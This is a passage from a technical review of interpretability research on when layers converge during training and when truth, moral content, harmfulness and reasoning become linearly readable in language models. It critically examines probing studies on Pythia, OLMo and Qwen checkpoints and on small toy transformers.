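Researchers have used the fourth protocol mainly to study the order in which layers approach their final state. In 2017, Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to compare every layer of two image classifiers during training with every layer at the end of training. Layers closer to the input settled earlier, except for some at the very top. They therefore proposed "freeze training", which stops updating the lower layers early. This saved computation and appeared to improve accuracy on new images.

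The similarity curves can be misleading because a layer's activations depend on its own weights and on those of every layer below it. Even if all the weights kept changing at the same rate, the changes would accumulate with depth and the upper layers could appear to settle later. The success of freeze training is more direct evidence that the lower layers needed less training.

*Understanding Domain Learning in Language Models Through Subpopulation Analysis* (Zhao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) used SVCCA to compare two BERT models after each pass through their training data. Both started from the same weights, but one was trained on five categories of product review and the other on a single category. Similarity between the models fell more at deeper layers, and by the end the similarity scores for the first and last layers differed by 0.428. But ten networks with random weights, compared in pairs,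 also showed a gap of 0.139 between those layers, so about a third of the trained models' gap might come from depth alone.

Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, trained a language model with two recurrent layers, an older architecture, for 50 passes through 227 million tokens of Wikipedia. The lower layer settled slightly after the upper one. Raghu and colleagues had found the opposite in a language model with five recurrent layers, and Saphra and Lopez suggested that their own much larger training set might explain the difference.

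Saphra and Lopez also compared SVCCA with classifiers trained to predict parts of speech, word meanings or article topics from the activations. The classifiers' accuracy stayed roughly the same throughout training, although the activations and the model's performance changed substantially. Saphra and Lopez concluded that such classifiers are ineffective for studying how models learn.

That conclusion is too strong. Their first measurement came after a full pass through the data, by which time the properties may already have been readable. If so, we would expect accuracy to stay flat from then on. Their classifiers also had a nonlinear layer, which can compensate for changes that would affect a linear probe.

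For their main results, Saphra and Lopez used SVCCA to compare the language model with separate networks trained to predict each property. Similarity was highest for the part-of-speech network and slowest to stabilize for the topic network. But the model was consistently less similar to the topic network than to one trained on shuffled topic labels, so the rise in the topic curve is weak evidence that the model was learning topics. Two language models that differed only in their starting weights reached a similarity of at most about 0.64, so that is a more realistic ceiling for these curves than 1.

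By 2024, the Pythia checkpoints had made it possible to repeat the analysis on transformers of several sizes. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) used linear CKA to compare each checkpoint with the final one in five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, measuring what each layer's attention and feed-forward parts add to the residual stream. Earlier layers settled sooner at every size, and larger models settled sooner overall. After 20% of training, the average CKA in the largest model was 0.8 for the feed-forward parts and 0.7 for attention, compared with about 0.5 in the two smallest models.

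The effect of size should be treated with caution for two reasons. First, CKA mostly reflects the directions with the most variance, so directions with less variance may have kept changing after the curve levelled off. Second, the largest model was Pythia-2.8B, and Xun and later Ravulapalli and Chadha found duplicate checkpoints at that size. If Diehl Martinez and colleagues used those duplicates, their largest model would look more stable than it was. The analysis is worth repeating with checkpoints whose weights are known to differ.

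A later check supports the order of the layers but not such early dates. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) describes each layer by a dictionary of activations. The method goes through text and adds an activation to the dictionary whenever a weighted sum of a few existing entries can't reproduce it closely enough. Each entry corresponds to a particular token in a particular prompt, so comparing two checkpoints only requires dividing the number of entries they share by the number of distinct entries across both dictionaries.

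Leask and colleagues applied this to Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using checkpoints 10,000 steps apart. Before training ended, only the first two layers reached a similarity of 1 with the last checkpoint, and they did so in the final third of training. Just before the end, similarity was progressively lower for later layers.

These results may be consistent with those of Diehl Martinez and colleagues, who counted a layer as converging early if its CKA reached 0.45 within the first 10% of training. A CKA of 0.45 is far from identity, while a dictionary similarity of 1 requires every entry to match. The two studies also took activations from different points in the layer.

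The dictionary method may be the better of the two at telling similar representations apart. Leask and colleagues repeated Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test on five copies of GPT-2 small. The dictionary method matched layers correctly 88% of the time, compared with 69% for linear CKA and 50% for SVCCA. For GPT-2 medium the figures were 89%, 61% and 44%. A measure that fails to distinguish neighbouring layers may also fail to distinguish neighbouring checkpoints, which would make a layer seem to settle earlier than it does.

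## When truth, harm and moral content become readable during pretraining

This kind of timeline follows earlier studies of grammar. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2023) probed language models for nine tasks, from syntax to reasoning, over 2 million training steps and five random seeds. Syntax became readable after about 0.5% of training, while probe performance on tasks that depend more on meaning kept improving for much longer. Researchers can now also train a crosscoder, a network that learns one shared set of features for several checkpoints. It lets them find features that appear or disappear during training, and they don't have to choose a property in advance.

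It is harder to tell when truth, harm and moral content become readable during pretraining than when syntax does. Texts that differ in truth, harm or morality often differ in vocabulary too, so a probe may be telling them apart by vocabulary alone. Each estimate below for a full-sized model also comes from a single pretraining run.

### How truth becomes readable in a toy model

It isn't obvious why a model that only predicts the next token should represent truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that false statements cluster, so a text that contains one false statement is more likely to contain another. A model that detects the first can then better predict what follows. In a set of annotated news articles, they found that two events labelled "certainly false" occurred in the same article about twice as often as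 expected by chance. This is weak support, because the label marks events that did not happen, and an article can truthfully report that an event did not happen.

They tested the idea on artificial data in which each example has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. Each of the 512 subjects has one correct attribute. In 99% of the examples both attributes are correct, and in the other 1% both are random. The model can therefore use the first pair to predict whether the attribute it has memorised for the second subject is likely to appear.

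If ρ is the share of true examples and there are many possible attributes, this knowledge lowers the best achievable loss on the last token by

*H*(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

The gain from representing truth is 1 bit when half the examples are true (ρ = 0.5), but only 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99 and 0.01 bits at ρ = 0.999. A smaller gain weakens the training pressure to represent truth. Consistent with this, the linear encoding appeared later in training as the share of true examples rose.

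In the main experiment, a transformer with one attention layer was trained on 50,000 batches of 128 examples. Within the first 1,000 batches, it memorized the facts and gave the memorized attribute a probability near 1, even after a false first pair. A linear probe could not yet separate true first pairs from false ones. The separation appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and at roughly the same time the model began to use the distinction, lowering its confidence after a false pair. In Pythia, Xun found that a probe's ability to read truth and the model's use of it emerged far apart.

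The toy model is small enough to show where the separation comes from. When the model reaches the second subject, attention has added a vector that depends on the first subject, *a*(*x*), to one that depends on the first attribute, *b*(*y*). No linear probe can detect truth in a sum like this. The true pairs France–Paris and Italy–Rome contain the same parts as the false pairs France–Rome and Italy–Paris, so any such probe must give the two groups the same average score.

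However, the vectors differ in length. After training, the two parts largely cancel when the attribute is correct, so the vector is shorter after a true pair than after a false one. Normalization then rescales every vector to the same length. Suppose one component of the vector is always 1, and the rest has length 1 after a true pair and 2 after a false one. If normalization gives every vector length 1, the fixed component becomes 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 after a true pair and 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 after a false one, and a linear probe can separate these values. The same rescaling enlarges the scores for the second attribute after a true pair, so the model's prediction is more confident when its memory is reliable.

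The trained models matched this account. Probes succeeded after normalization, but before it they did no better than guessing the most common label. The encoding still appeared when 99.9% of the examples were true, but not when all of them were. So in this setting, when truth becomes readable depends on how many falsehoods the training data contains and how quickly the model learns the facts.

### Truth in larger models

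Ravfogel and colleagues next trained small transformers with 2, 5 or 9 layers on English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts and false variants of them. They again paired true statements with true ones and false with false. The models again memorized the facts rapidly, then developed a linear encoding of truth. This experiment shows that the effect carries over to natural sentences and a fuller architecture. It doesn't show that ordinary web text would produce the effect, because the researchers built the clustering of true and false statements into the data.

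For evidence from ordinary text, they tested the Pythia-6.9B checkpoints. They gave each checkpoint a series of statements in which those before the last were either all true or all false. They measured how often the model completed the last statement correctly and how well a probe detected whether the earlier statements were true. They also measured the entropy gap shown in the table, which is how much more uncertain the model was about the last word after false statements than after true ones.

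| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.383 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 | 0.219 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.667 | 0.286 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 | 0.355 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.802 | 0.421 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 | 0.518 |

The change here is gradual. Recall of facts reaches half its final level at about step 5,000, and the probe covers half the distance from chance to its final AUROC at about step 10,000. The probe lags behind recall, as in the toy model, but it improves while the model is still learning facts. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the two phases overlap because a real model keeps meeting new facts throughout training. In Pythia, the separation builds up gradually over many layers, and they found no evidence that normalization creates it.

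The early scores are too noisy to show exactly when truth becomes readable. A probe on an untrained network should score about 0.5, but this one scored 0.383 at step 0, so a score such as 0.587 at step 3,000 could be partly chance. The probe also detects whether the preceding statements are true, which is not quite the same as detecting whether the statement the model is processing is true.

The entropy gap grows earlier than the probe's score. By step 3,000, the gap has reached 42% of its final size, while the score has made only 26% of its eventual rise above chance. The model's output may already respond to false context at that point. But false statements also contain unlikely combinations of words, which alone could make a model less certain about what follows.

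A better test set would make it harder for a probe to succeed without using factual information. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built one with more than a million short statements from a public database. Each pair of statements shares a template and a subject, as in "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence ending in "United States Marine Corps". The false ending is always the correct answer for another subject. They also split the data by relation, so each probe is tested on kinds of fact absent from its training data.

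Even in this set, spelling helps reveal the answer in two of the test relations. For instance, Genichi Kawakami's given name is more likely to be Gen'ichi than Angelo. A classifier given only a single statement reached an AUROC of 0.85 on given names and 0.61 on the other relation.

Wu and Wei mainly studied finished models, but they also probed twelve checkpoints from pretraining and found that probe error, defined as 1 − AUROC, fell as pretraining went on. They suggest that a single law might relate the error to model size and length of training. Their main experiments show that every model scores near chance when the probe has very few labels, so a property can seem to become readable late in pretraining because the probe had too little data.

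### Moral words and moral context

Reblitz-Richardson's study of OLMo-2 1B shows how much an onset can depend on the test sentences. Besides the probe for morally loaded words, it includes probes for sentiment, grammaticality, and moral differences that depend on context. In the context pairs, the action stays the same and one or two milder words change, as in "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today" and the same sentence with "humiliate" instead of "protect". The 37 checkpoints cover the first 36,000 training steps, or about 76 billion tokens.

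The table gives the first checkpoint at which accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reached 70%. It also gives the accuracy of a classifier that only counts words and does not use the model.

| Property | Word-counting accuracy | Onset (step) | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Sentiment | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral context | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
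| Syntax | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

The onsets follow the same order as the word-counting scores. Models may learn moral words first, then moral context, then syntax, but the order could equally arise because a probe succeeds earlier when single words reveal more of the answer. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and does not treat the order as evidence of moral understanding.

The date for syntax is also hard to reconcile with other results. He et al. could distinguish singular from plural subjects in Pythia-6.9B almost perfectly by step 512. Pythia-6.9B is a larger model, but the tasks and probes also differ, and syntax, like morality, is too broad to have a single onset. Reblitz-Richardson's syntax pairs include scrambled word order, and his probes use activations averaged over the whole sentence, which discards much of the information about position. That averaging may also explain why the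 probes for syntax and moral context both level off at 77%.

The pairs used to probe for moral context come in four kinds, which vary the motive, the person affected, the consequence, or the roles and circumstances. As a stricter test, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three kinds and tested them on the fourth, which shares almost none of its changed words with the other three. In the finished model, these probes were 84.8% accurate on average, compared with 59.8% for the word-counting classifier, and at least 80% accurate on each kind.

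The accuracy of this transfer rose from 55% in the untrained network to 67% at step 2,000 and 78% at step 5,000, then levelled off at about 82% by step 9,000. It passed 70% at step 3,000, but ordinary accuracy averaged over the layers didn't reach that level until step 5,000, so the choice between two reasonable tests shifts the measured onset by 2,000 steps.

This result rules out memorized words, but the probe may still be detecting sentiment. "Humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are negative words, and a trained model gives such words related vectors. A probe could transfer to new words by detecting how negative they are, which a word-counting classifier cannot do. Some of the pairs are evidence against this explanation. In one, the moral version gives bread to a "hungry" stranger and the immoral version gives it to a "wealthy" one, so a sentiment detector would tend to get the pair wrong.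 Applying the existing sentiment probe to the moral pairs at each checkpoint would test this explanation directly.

### What fragility measures

The accuracy of the moral-word probe stops changing by about step 4,000, so Reblitz-Richardson proposed a second measure he calls fragility. He fits a probe on ordinary activations, then adds Gaussian noise to the test activations. The critical noise, σ\*, is the smallest noise level at which accuracy falls below 60%, and a representation with a low σ\* is fragile.

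The mathematics of a linear probe shows what this measures. Let *m*ᵢ be the distance of example *i* from the probe's decision boundary, with a negative sign if the example is on the wrong side. Noise with standard deviation σ in every direction moves the example towards or away from the boundary by a random amount with the same standard deviation, so the expected accuracy is

accuracy(σ) = average over *i* of Φ(*m*ᵢ/σ),

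where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If every example is at distance *m*, accuracy reaches 60% when σ is about 3.9*m*. Critical noise is therefore a measure of the typical distance from the boundary.

Reblitz-Richardson describes fragility as sensitive to both the margin between the classes and the redundancy of the representation. But for a linear probe, redundancy affects fragility only by changing the margin. If a second, independent dimension encodes the property as strongly as the first, the distance between the class means grows by a factor of √2, and the critical noise rises by the same factor.

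The formula also shows that critical noise depends on the scale of the activations, which weakens it as a measure of robustness. If every activation doubles, every distance doubles and so does the critical noise, although the model represents the property exactly as before. In OLMo-2 1B, the typical size of the activations grows about eightfold from the early layers to the late ones, so later layers would appear more robust even if the classes were equally well separated everywhere.

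Reblitz-Richardson found this problem and repeated his analysis after scaling the activations to the same size at every layer and checkpoint. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, the average critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7 without scaling but rose from 13.8 to 15.0 with it. The ratio between late and early layers was 7.1 at step 36,000 without scaling, but stayed near 2 throughout training with it. Most of the change that had seemed not to affect accuracy was therefore a change in the size of the activations.

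The scaled measure may still have missed something, because the noise levels were coarse (0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100). A single layer that moves from 10 to 30 raises the average over 16 layers by 1.25, as much as the whole change from 13.8 to 15.0. For moral context, the scaled value rose from 4.1 to 5.9, an increase of more than 40%. Reblitz-Richardson calls this flat, but the grid is too coarse to show whether the increase is real.

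One experiment gives better evidence for fragility as a measure. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned three copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint: one on fables and fairy tales, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on text by Darwin. Probe accuracy ended at 74% or 75% in all three, but the copy trained on repeated statements was the most fragile.

That difference remained in a more careful analysis, which corrected for scale and calculated the critical noise directly from the distances. The scaled critical noise was 1.37 for the repeated statements, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The correction removed about two-thirds of the original gap, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference from the fables ran from 0.01 to 0.91. There was only one fine-tuning run of each kind, so the result is suggestive at best.

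Fragility can therefore add information beyond accuracy, but only after it is corrected for scale. The evidence from pretraining does not yet show that it adds any. Measures that account for the spread of the activations, such as their canonical correlation with the labels, do not need this correction.

### Harmfulness probes on an untrained network

The results for harmful requests show most clearly how vocabulary can produce a false onset. Maruyama and Pace studied 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from the start of pretraining to the final assistant model. Their write-up has not been peer-reviewed, and the copy on the forum LessWrong carries an automated rejection notice, but the experiments include several useful controls.

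One study used harmful prompts in seven categories from the BeaverTails dataset and harmless prompts from Alpaca. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the difference between the harmful and harmless means as the direction and used it to score held-out prompts from the same two datasets. AUROC was already about 0.9 or higher near initialization, when the network could not have learned anything about harm. The researchers had expected it to rise during training.

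An untrained network can do this because it still assigns a different random vector to each token. Suppose that each vector *e*_w has length 1 and that a prompt's activation is simply the average of its tokens' vectors. If token *w* makes up a share *f*_H(*w*) of the harmful text and *f*_S(*w*) of the harmless text, the difference of means is

Δ = Σ_w [*f*_H(*w*) − *f*_S(*w*)] *e*_w.

In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the dot product of two random vectors of length 1 is typically about 0.016. The score of a new prompt is therefore close to the average of *f*_H(*w*) − *f*_S(*w*) over its tokens. This amounts to counting words, and a prompt scores highly if its words are more common in BeaverTails than in Alpaca. Real transformer layers complicate the calculation, but they preserve much of the information about which tokens are present.

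Maruyama and Pace tested this explanation by changing the test prompts and keeping the directions the same.

| Test prompts | AUROC near initialization |
|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the original datasets | about 0.9 or higher |
| The same requests, reworded to avoid the original vocabulary | about 0.6–0.8 |
| Harmful prompts and harmless versions with the same structure | about 0.5–0.7 |

The score falls as the cues disappear. Maruyama and Pace call the last range near chance, but 0.7 is well above chance, perhaps because the words that make a request harmful still differ between the two versions. When they also used harmless versions with altered phrasing, some early scores rose again. The two sets of harmless prompts did not differ in harmfulness, so the extra separation must have come from the phrasing.

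With the reworded prompts, AUROC did rise over training, although with sharp jumps, and was high and stable in the post-trained models. That rise may reflect learning about harm, but the rewording also introduced a new difference between the two sets of prompts. The language model that rewrote them was told to use obscure slang and to match length and punctuation only for the harmful prompts.

A comparison with truth supports the vocabulary explanation. Maruyama and Pace applied the same method to statements about cities, where counting words helps little, and found that AUROC started much lower and rose gradually through pretraining.

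Other patterns in their data also suggest that the results reflect vocabulary or general changes in the network. The seven kinds of harm had nearly identical AUROC curves, and the average activation for harmless prompts moved at the same points in training as the averages for harmful ones. The pattern of similarities between the harm categories was already partly visible at step 0. Even the direction from the untrained network separated harmful from harmless prompts well at later checkpoints, so good transfer between checkpoints does not prove that a direction represents harm.

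Maruyama and Pace shuffled the training labels 20 times and found an average AUROC of 0.512, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. At later checkpoints, however, individual shuffles gave very high or very low scores. The difference between the means of two random groups tends to lie along the directions in which activations vary most. If one of those directions happens to separate the two datasets, a probe trained on shuffled labels can score far above or below 0.5.

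Removing all vocabulary cues is difficult. For their own harmfulness dataset, Wu and Wei had a language model write roughly half a million harmful requests, each paired with a harmless version that kept as many of the same words as possible. In one pair, the harmful request is about which printer makes passable "twenty pound" notes at home, and the harmless version replaces those words with "stage money". A program tracked words that appeared more often on one side while the model wrote, but pairs with "never" only in the harmful request still outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless one by 13,896. Further editing reduced that difference to 7,377.

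### Which onsets survive the controls

The onset for moral context has the strongest support. Probes began to transfer to new kinds of sentence at about step 3,000 of OLMo-2 1B's pretraining (roughly 6 billion tokens), and their transfer levelled off by step 9,000 (roughly 19 billion). The onset remains after controlling for memorized words, but there is still no control for sentiment. The step-1,000 onset for moral words is also real, but it marks when vocabulary becomes separable.

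The evidence that truth becomes readable gradually is stronger than the evidence for any particular date. Three studies with different models and test sets found a gradual rise, and in the two that reported results for an untrained network, the probe's score did not start high. Pythia-6.9B reached the halfway point of the rise at about step 10,000, or roughly 21 billion tokens. That is close to the range for moral context in OLMo, but the models differ in size, data and architecture, so the figures don't show which property becomes readable first. The abrupt transition in the toy model does not appear in Pythia's measurements.

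There is no reliable estimate yet of when harmfulness becomes readable during pretraining. A probe score of 0.9 at initialization does not show when a model begins to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and the later rise in scores on reworded prompts is too irregular to date. Fitting probes to matched pairs like Wu and Wei's at each Olmo 3 checkpoint would be a better test if the probes also had to outperform both probes on an untrained network and a classifier that only counts words.

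## When reasoning ability appears: pretraining or post-training

A model can work out an answer while it writes, so its activations may not contain the answer until a few hundred tokens after it finishes reading the question. To find out when reasoning ability appears during training, researchers therefore probe both straight after the question and after the chain of thought, which is the model's written-out reasoning. Results from probing after the question suggest that reasoning comes from pretraining, while results from probing after the chain of thought suggest that post-training plays a much larger role.

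### Probing before the model writes

*Reasoning as State Transition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The base model had only pretraining, as did Math, which continued from the base model on mathematical text. Instruct and Math-Instruct added ordinary post-training to these two. R1Distill and OpenR1 were trained by distillation, which here means supervised fine-tuning to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. SimpleRL continued from Math with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

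They used four tasks. Zebra puzzles give clues about who lives in which house. MuseD requires working out how two terms are related from premises such as "All S are Q", which can take up to 25 steps of deduction. MATH contains competition-style mathematics problems. HaluEval tests factual knowledge and needs little reasoning, so it served as a control. Each task had a true/false and a multiple-choice form, and the two logic tasks had three levels of difficulty, for 16 versions in all.

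The probe was not purely linear. A puzzle has many possible questions, so Zhang and colleagues added marker tokens to show which house or person the question was about. They trained a linear classifier on the last activation of the final layer, the vectors for these markers, and a small (rank-4) change to the layer that turns tokens into vectors. The rest of the model stayed frozen, but the trained markers and embeddings affect everything it computes afterwards, so training them on up to 20,000 labelled examples could teach the model what the task requires. A high score therefore shows that the model can do the task in one pass with a little training, but not that it was already computing the answer.

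The table shows accuracy before the models generate any text. The last two columns give the largest improvement over the base model among the other six models.

| Task | Guessing (%) | Untrained network (%) | Base model (%) | Largest gain in probing (points) | Largest gain in written answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, true/false | 50 | 53.70 | 64.90 | 10.75 | 49.05 |
| MATH, two options | 50 | 51.45 | 60.95 | 12.05 | 54.25 |
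| Zebra, true/false, hard | 50 | 52.20 | 60.25 | 2.05 | 30.05 |
| Zebra, multiple choice, hard | 22.22 | 25.00 | 37.00 | 2.95 | 12.75 |
| MuseD, true/false, hard | 50 | 51.72 | 92.44 | 3.56 | 19.96 |
| MuseD, multiple choice, hard | 25 | 35.28 | 89.08 | 3.44 | 15.92 |
| MuseD, multiple choice, easy | 25 | 57.24 | 100 | 0 | 14.24 |
| HaluEval, two options | 50 | 51.13 | 60.81 | 4.22 | 32.15 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models acquire their reasoning ability in pretraining. Probes on the base model score well above chance, later training usually raises those scores by less than five points, and in 10 of the 16 versions the probe was more accurate than the written answers. They tested finished models rather than pretraining checkpoints, so even if they are right, their results don't show when in pretraining the ability appeared.

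### Easier routes to the same scores

The MuseD scores, though the most impressive, are probably the least informative. In the easy and medium versions, every premise is needed for the conclusion. Under the usual rules of deduction, the conclusion contains "not" only if one of the premises does, and it begins with "There exists" only if one of the premises does. These words alone largely determine which of the four possible relations is correct, so the model doesn't need to follow the chain of deductions.

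This shortcut would explain several of the results. The untrained network scored 57% and 55% on the easy and medium multiple-choice versions, although Zhang and colleagues describe its accuracy as close to guessing. Its accuracy fell to 35% on the hard version, which adds irrelevant premises that make the cue less reliable. It stayed near 50% on the true/false versions, where the label depends on whether the statement matches the premises. Counting words can't determine this, just as it can't for the matching cities and countries in the section on linear probes. The base model scored 100% on the easy and medium versions and lost accuracy only when the irrelevant premises appeared. Training a classifier on only the words in the premises would test this explanation directly.

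The hard Zebra puzzles may also be easier than they look. In the example shown by Zhang and colleagues, one clue is simply that Arnold lives in the second of the five houses. If the base model could read the answer to one question in five directly from the clues and guessed the rest, it would score 60% on the true/false version and about 38% on the multiple-choice version, close to its actual scores of 60.25% and 37.00%. One example can't show how common such clues are, but scores this low don't require much deduction.

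MATH is less open to these shortcuts, but the probe only has to recognize a correct answer, while the model has to produce one. A program generated the wrong answers, and some may look implausible to anyone who has read a lot of mathematics. Zhang and colleagues removed a similar cue from HaluEval, where the false answers had been long sentences and the true ones short phrases. They report no equivalent check for MATH, such as probing the candidate answers without the questions.

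They also offer a mathematical argument that the probe is too small to have learned the tasks by itself. If the model knows nothing about *N* balanced true/false labels and the probe's weights can store *P* bits, the expected accuracy on the training data is at most

1/2 + √((ln 2 / 2) · *P*/*N*).

The bound permits perfect accuracy once *P* reaches 0.72*N*. For MATH's 7,500 training problems, that is about 5,400 bits, which would fit in fewer than 200 32-bit numbers, so the bound rules out very little here. The untrained network's scores are better evidence. They were close to chance on MATH and Zebra, so the base model's higher scores there depend on what it learned in pretraining.

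### How much later training adds

Probe accuracy on MATH rose by more than ten points, so the summary that it rises by less than five does not fit this dataset. On the true/false version, the best later model scored 75.65%, which raised the margin over guessing from 14.9 points to 25.65. On the two-option version, the margin rose from 10.95 points to 23.

These gains may not come from post-training, because the six later models include Math, which received more pretraining but no post-training. Two smaller replications do not settle the question. In the Llama 3.1 8B family, which had no model with extra mathematical pretraining, the largest gains on the two MATH versions were 4.15 and 1.85 points, which would fit an effect of such pretraining. But Qwen2.5-1.5B gained only 4.50 and 1.90 points, even though it has a Math version.

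The small gains elsewhere are also hard to interpret. Four of the 16 versions could not show a gain because the base model's probe was already at 100%. On the hard Zebra puzzles, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If the errors were independent and no model had improved, the best of six models would still beat the base model by about 1.4 points on average, so gains of 2 to 3 points are barely distinguishable from no gain.

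The gains in written answers are much larger, but they do not measure reasoning alone. On the two-option version of MATH, accuracy rose by 54.25 points, so the base model scored at most 45.75%. Guessing between the two options would have scored about 50%, so some of the improvement must come from giving answers in a form the scoring program could recognize. HaluEval needs little reasoning, yet accuracy on its two-option version rose by 32.15 points. Dividing the probe gain by the gain in written answers, as Zhang and colleagues do, therefore exaggerates how much of the progress in reasoning happened outside the activations they probed.

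### Probing after the reasoning

Zhang and colleagues split each response at its line breaks and probed after progressively longer portions, up to 5,120 tokens, to see how probe accuracy changed as the model wrote. Accuracy stayed roughly level on HaluEval. It rose on Zebra and MATH, with the largest gains in the distilled models. On MuseD, where it started nearly perfect, it tended to fall, especially in the strongest reasoning models.

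They next gave Instruct reasoning written by other models. When Instruct read R1Distill's reasoning, its probe scores followed R1Distill's curve more closely than its own. Rows of dots as long as the reasoning did not improve the scores, nor did repeating the question up to five times or inserting reasoning about an unrelated decryption problem. Even the base model's scores improved when it read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

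The content of the reasoning therefore matters more than the extra computation. But a good chain of thought usually states the answer, and from then on the probe may only be detecting the stated answer. Cutting each text just before it first mentions the answer would show whether this is the case.

Either way, the base model could already use good reasoning when someone else supplied it, and the distilled models could also write such reasoning themselves. A probe applied before they start writing would not detect that second ability. This supports part of Zhang and colleagues' conclusion, since pretraining provides the ability to follow an argument, but post-training has a much larger role in producing one.

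A further comparison weakens the case that the early probe detects the ability that produces the written answers. For each problem, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the probability the probe gave to the correct answer predicted a correct written answer from the model. The table gives the AUROC for the hard versions and MATH.

| Task | Instruct, before writing | Instruct, after | R1Distill, before writing | R1Distill, after |
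|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuseD, true/false | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Zebra, true/false | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Zebra, multiple choice | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| MATH, true/false | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| MATH, two options | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.85 |

Before the model starts writing, the probe barely predicts which problems the model will solve. The probe's early and late probabilities are also only weakly related, with rank correlations between 0.08 and 0.36. If the early activations contained a solution that the model then wrote out, both relationships should be much stronger. Noise in the early probes will have weakened them somewhat, but is unlikely to explain values this close to chance.

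### Learning to reason from scratch

Qwen's developers mixed many kinds of text into its pretraining, so it is impossible to tell which kind gave the model its reasoning ability. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, avoided this problem by training small 12-layer transformers from scratch on artificial facts. Each model learned facts about 1,000 entities, such as that one entity has a height of 72. It also trained on problems that combine several facts, such as finding the tallest of three entities. The training problems used 90% of the entities, and the test problems used the remaining 10%, whose individual facts the model had also learned.

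For each task, one model learned to give only the answer, and another learned to write the relevant facts first. The table gives accuracy on the test problems after 200,000 training steps.

| Task | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Compare 3 entities | 91% | 96% |
| Sort 3 entities | 18% | 92% |
| Sort 4 entities | 4% | 83% |
| Follow a chain of 2 relations | 0% | 100% |
| Find the entity that meets 2 conditions | 0% | 1% |

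All the models solved new problems about the familiar entities perfectly, so the failures are failures to generalize. Written steps helped most where the second step depends on the result of the first, as in a chain of relations. They did not help with the last task, finding the one entity common to two lists. The model could usually write out both lists correctly but could not find the overlap. Architecture also mattered. Mamba, which does not use attention, failed to generalize on the comparison task even with written steps.

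Pengmei and colleagues dated the onset of generalization by fitting an S-shaped curve to test accuracy at step *t*:

accuracy(*t*) = *L* / (1 + exp(−*s*(log₁₀ *t* − log₁₀ *t*₀))).

Here *L* is the final accuracy, *s* is the steepness, and *t*₀ is the step at which accuracy reaches half of *L*. For sorting with written steps, *t*₀ depended on both the difficulty of the problem and the mix of training data:

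| Training problems per basic fact | 3 entities | 4 entities | 5 entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 86,000 | 148,000 | 200,000 |
| 7.2 | 66,000 | 121,000 | 183,000 |
| 12.6 | 55,000 | 85,000 | 118,000 |

The onset varies almost fourfold even though the network and the basic skill stay the same. This makes it doubtful that reasoning appears at a single point in a large model's training, where the data contains problems of every difficulty in very unequal amounts.

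The fitted onsets should be compared with care, because *t*₀ is the point at which each model reaches half of its own ceiling. In one comparison of three entities, *t*₀ was training step 16,000 with written steps and 120,000 without them. But the ceilings were 94% and 60%, so accuracy at *t*₀ was 47% in the first case and only 30% in the second. The fitted curve for the answer-only model would not reach 47% until about step 216,000, after training had ended. Some fits also extrapolate well beyond the data, and one estimated a ceiling of 105%.

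Pengmei and colleagues also found that, in the middle of training, the models often gave the right answer after writing at least one wrong step. This mismatch later disappeared. They interpret it as a temporary phase in which the models learn a shortcut to the answer instead of using the steps they wrote.

The gap has more benign explanations. A model that writes 71 instead of 72 for the tallest entity can still choose the right entity using the numbers it wrote. It can also write a wrong step and then guess the answer, and a random guess among three entities is right a third of the time. For sorting, the answer score gives partial credit while the combined score requires every token to be right, which creates a gap by itself. To find out whether the model relies on its written steps, researchers would have to change a step and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

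### Depth and training time

Pengmei and colleagues also fitted linear probes for the final answer at every layer and at many points in training. On the comparison task, probes on the answer-only model failed in the early layers, improved through the middle ones and did best near the output. In the model with written steps, probe accuracy was high at every layer. They explain that little remains to be computed once the steps are in the context. That explanation requires the probe to come after the written steps, but they describe applying it at the last token of the question, which later tokens cannot influence. They also designed a probe for whether the model had retrieved each entity's value, but report no results from it.

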